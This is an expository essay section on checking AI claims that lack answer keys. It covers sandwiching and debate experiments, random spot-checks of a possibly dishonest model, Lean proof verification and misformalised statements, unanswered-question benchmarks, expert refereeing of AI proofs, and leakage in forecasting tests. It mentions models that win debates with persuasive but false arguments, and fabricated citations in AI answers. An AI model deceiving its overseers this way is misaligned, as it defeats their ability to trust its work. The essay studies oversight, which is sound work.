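All of these experiments used questions that somebody could answer, so their results describe the checkable part of a model's work and may suffer from the same selection bias as ordinary scores. A more specific objection is that the experiments may not reproduce the size and kind of knowledge gap that an expert would face when supervising a stronger model. A layperson supervising a model on surgery lacks knowledge that the model learned from textbooks and can often pass on through patient explanation. The expert may instead face a claim that no human has ever understood, supported by reasoning that nobody has had occasion to explain. Anthropic acknowledges that its own trial has a related weakness, because multiple-choice questions are common on the web and the model had in some sense practised the task.

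Everyday experience gives some reason for doubt even about the smaller gap. A business owner who knows no law has to rely on a lawyer to draft a contract and usually gets a worse one than an owner who is also a lawyer would write, even though people have had centuries to solve that problem. However, people can question a hundred copies of a model separately or erase its memory of the previous conversation, and a client can't do either with a lawyer.

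Defenders of sandwiching reply that no better test exists. Nobody can score a method on claims whose truth is unknown, so the alternative is to use it on them untested. Cotra argued that if the same method worked in several fields, and for judges at several levels of knowledge, there would be no particular reason to expect it to fail just as models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This argument is reasonable for small steps but weaker for a model far ahead of every expert.

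Researchers can vary the gap in ability between judge and model to see how the success of oversight changes. In 2025 work cited by Elasky and colleagues, Joshua Engels and co-authors did this in four games and found that oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger. For a given gap, debate succeeded most often. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debates used questions of constant difficulty, so stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers rather than because they weighed arguments better.

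It also matters why a judge rejects a wrong answer. A judge who rejects a false proof because it is clumsily written will be marked correct in most experiments, but will accept the next false proof if it reads well. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong, so researchers can check whether the judge found the actual flaw. They could also use the notes to tell whether scores fall on harder questions because judges can't follow sound arguments or because debaters increasingly win with bad ones. The second would be worse, because a developer who trained models on the verdicts would be rewarding them for deception.

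Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. If people with 20 minutes, a search engine and a cash bonus can't reliably catch GPT-4's mistakes in contract law, the same procedure is unlikely to work on a stronger model's mistakes in a field without textbooks. Success in contract law wouldn't show that the procedure works in that harder case. The failures so far involve simple procedures, and Recchia and colleagues say their results don't count against multi-round debates, which they did not test.

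For some claims, an overseer can use checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and so doesn't have to assume that experimental results carry over to new cases. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to have drawn up a conference schedule without conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, and at least one is broken, the chance of finding a fault is at least 1/J, however clever or dishonest the model is. If a tenth of the requirements are broken, 29 random checks will find a fault about 95 per cent of the time. If only one in 50 is broken, the organiser needs about 149 checks for the same chance. This guarantee comes from the structure of the task, so it doesn't depend on how a weaker model behaved in an experiment, but it does depend on the organiser carrying out each check correctly. Zhang and colleagues used a second model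 as the organiser in their simulations, so they didn't measure how often people would check correctly.

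## Claims that can be checked later or by other means

Some claims that have no answer key today can still be checked independently. A program can verify a proof that no human can follow, experts can examine a new answer to an unsolved question, and most forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

### How a program checks a proof

To check a theorem in Lean, someone first writes the statement as code and defines every term in it. A person or a model then writes the proof, also as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well it reads, so a false argument fails even if it is eloquent.

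In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

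The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it a different way. A grader who checked only whether the theorem was true would have missed the error in the published proof.

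The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Lean has had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its checks, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Running a proof through several separately written checkers, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof, reduces this risk. Large proofs can also be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could check the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

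### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

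No proof of that version could pass, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, describes a problem that asked for an inequality and the cases where its two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out those cases. The audit also found problems whose meaning changed because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Under that rule, the statement "the safe limit minus a miner's dust dose is never negative" would be true for every miner, however much dust he had breathed.

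Such gaps matter when a company releases hundreds of proofs at once, as OpenAI did in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

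Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom's theorem takes only a few lines, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right.

The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had left a group off, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass, so the proof is evidence against that kind of error. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, an entry that admitted every finite simple group would make it trivial.

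*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses a similar idea to find bad translations. An AI auditor looks for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would suggest that the Lean statement is wrong. *M2F* (2026), a system for translating textbooks and papers into Lean, leaves the final decision to a human expert, because a model that reviews a statement may share the errors of the model that wrote it.

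For the valley report, someone would have to turn "never understates a miner's risk by more than 5 per cent" into a statement about all data that meet certain conditions, such as dust readings that are accurate to within a tenth. Lean could then verify a proof of that statement, but only measurements in the valley could show whether the readings were that accurate.

### Questions that nobody has answered

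Most questions have no formal version, so a program can't check the answers. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about three million questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers. Models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or subjective, and people chose the final set from the remaining 7,685.

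Experts couldn't read every candidate answer, so Nie and colleagues first screened the answers with model judges they call validators. A validator guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, which can show that the answer addresses a different question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative.

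The researchers tested the validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, of which about 65 matched the answer key. The most precise validator, which combined two models, passed 40 answers. Of these, 16 were right, and it rejected the other 49 right answers. A validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the key slightly more often, on 87 per cent of answers instead of 85.4. The key has many errors, so these figures are approximate. The validator was still useful for saving experts' time, because 40 per cent of the answers it passed were right, compared with 13 per cent of the whole set.

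On the unanswered questions, the validators passed few answers, and experts found most of those wrong:

| Model | Answers passed by the validator, out of 500 | Right, out of those that experts checked |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15.0%) | 4 of 46 |
| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5.0%) | 3 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5.0%) | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | None to check |

For 144 questions, at least one model gave an answer that passed the validators. By September 2025, experts had checked 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the validators could not look references up.

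The 11 per cent success rate may be too low because, as Nie and colleagues point out, showing that an answer is wrong is easier than confirming that it is right. The rate for all 144 questions could range from 7 per cent, if the answers to the other 53 are all wrong, to 44 per cent, if they are all right. Nobody systematically checked the rejected answers either. If the validators missed the same share of right answers here as the most precise one did on the exam, they rejected about three right answers for every right answer they passed.

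These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably solve many more questions. But a question can stay unanswered for years because no suitable expert has seen it, so a correct answer doesn't always show exceptional ability.

### Expert referees for unpublished proofs

Another option is to ask a question that one mathematician has solved but whose solution is unpublished. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten such questions in February 2026 and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week, so models couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. However, a valid proof may look nothing like the mathematician's, so an expert still has to read it. The first batch was not formally graded.

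*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test in which thirty specialists refereed 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten new problems. Two or three referees reviewed each solution, which was labeled with an animal's name to hide which system had written it. An editorial board then used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories.

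The referees could credit work that an answer key would have missed. On a problem about random processes, one system found a different proof from the human one, and it established a stronger intermediate result. Another problem asked for which probabilities an inequality holds, and its contributors knew only part of the answer. One system proved the inequality for a different set of values from theirs, and all three referees judged the work correct apart from minor revisions.

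They also caught errors that a non-specialist would probably have missed. One solution deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Many solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly, so a reader who judged by the amount of detail would have trusted them too much.

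Sometimes the referees couldn't settle a point. One solution relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a long time on the claim, thought it was probably true, and debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

In the third batch, in October, wrong answers lost points, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved 9 of 10 problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees scored attribution separately from correctness. They found the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions.

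These results cover problems that a human had solved in at most 8 pages, or 12 in the third batch. Referees can read proofs of that length in a two-day meeting, but not 43 million lines of code. Referees can also miss errors, as readers of the Unbalanced Group Theorem did.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, and uses neither referees nor model validators. Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. For example, anyone can confirm two proposed factors of a huge number by multiplying them. But the collection has to leave out problems whose solution is an argument in ordinary prose.

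Lean can check solutions to some of those problems if someone first translates the problems into Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The agent's failures don't show that the remaining conjectures are false, or that a better model couldn't prove them.

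### Waiting for the outcome

To test a forecaster properly, an evaluator asks about the future, waits, and compares the forecasts with what happened. The health authority would have to wait until 2035 to score its forecast of new diagnoses, and by then the model would be long out of date. A trial of drugs A and B would also take years, and its result would have a margin of error.

Researchers often test models on past events. They restrict a model to information from before a certain date and ask it what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such tests.

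The choice of questions can reveal an answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could include that question because her death in 2022 had settled it. A model that knew the test was taking place in 2025 could work out that the answer was "no", because a "yes" could not have been known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of clue in at least 3.8 per cent of one published set of questions and 10 per cent of another.

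Questions written from old news reports have a similar fault, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask that in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On the set that included this question, even weak programs could guess more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no answers from such clues. The criticism also applies to the news questions in Paleka's earlier study of consistency.

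Search engines also leak later knowledge. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages also change after their stated publication date. If a model can find human forecasts of the same events, it may match human accuracy by copying them.

A model may also have information about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Using only events after a model's release is safer, but it leaves fewer questions and again requires waiting for outcomes.

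### Why questions that resolve soon are unusual

Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of 100 closed mines will reopen before 2036, and 20 eventually do, two each year. After one year, only the questions about the two reopened mines are settled, because a "no" isn't final until 2036. A model that always answers "yes" has a perfect record so far. A model that gave every mine a 20 per cent chance has a Brier score of 0.64 on the two settled questions, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Over all 100 questions, the model that answered 20 per cent would score 0.16 and the model that always answered "yes" would score 0.80.

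Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. In the example, the evaluator would ask which mines will reopen within a year. This prevents early "yes" answers from distorting the score, but it leaves only short-term questions. A model that predicts next month's events well may be poor at predicting how a disease develops over a decade.

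The range of subjects is also selective, because many tests take their questions from forecasting websites, which favour topics that competitive forecasters enjoy. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on these topics carries over to others. Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 100 questions about American politics all depend on one election, a model that bets everything on the right candidate will score very well, even though it had about an even chance of picking that candidate by guessing.

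### Claims that none of these checks reaches

Neither a proof nor a later outcome can settle what a village's population was in 1911, and explanations of the past are even harder to check. One such explanation might be that the village's coal pit closed in 1931 because coal prices fell, and would have closed even without that year's strike. Letters between the directors might support this, but nobody can rerun 1931 without the strike. Some historical claims can be tested as forecasts. If the company's ledgers are due to be opened in 2030, an evaluator can ask the model now to predict what they will show.

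Claims about policy often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the claim is that screening every former miner would save more lives than spending the same money on ambulances. If the authority pays for screening in a valley, it can't observe what the ambulances would have achieved there over the same years. It could assign the two policies at random across many valleys and compare the average results. That would test the general claim, but it wouldn't show which policy would have been better in this valley. For a national law passed decades ago, there may be no similar place without the law for comparison.

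In ethics, a model might conclude that the authority should treat a few severely ill miners before many mildly ill ones. Lean could confirm that this follows from stated principles, and doctors could check the facts about each group's illness. But no outcome would show that the principles were right, because people who disagree about them can agree on every consequence of the decision. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral statements can be true at all.
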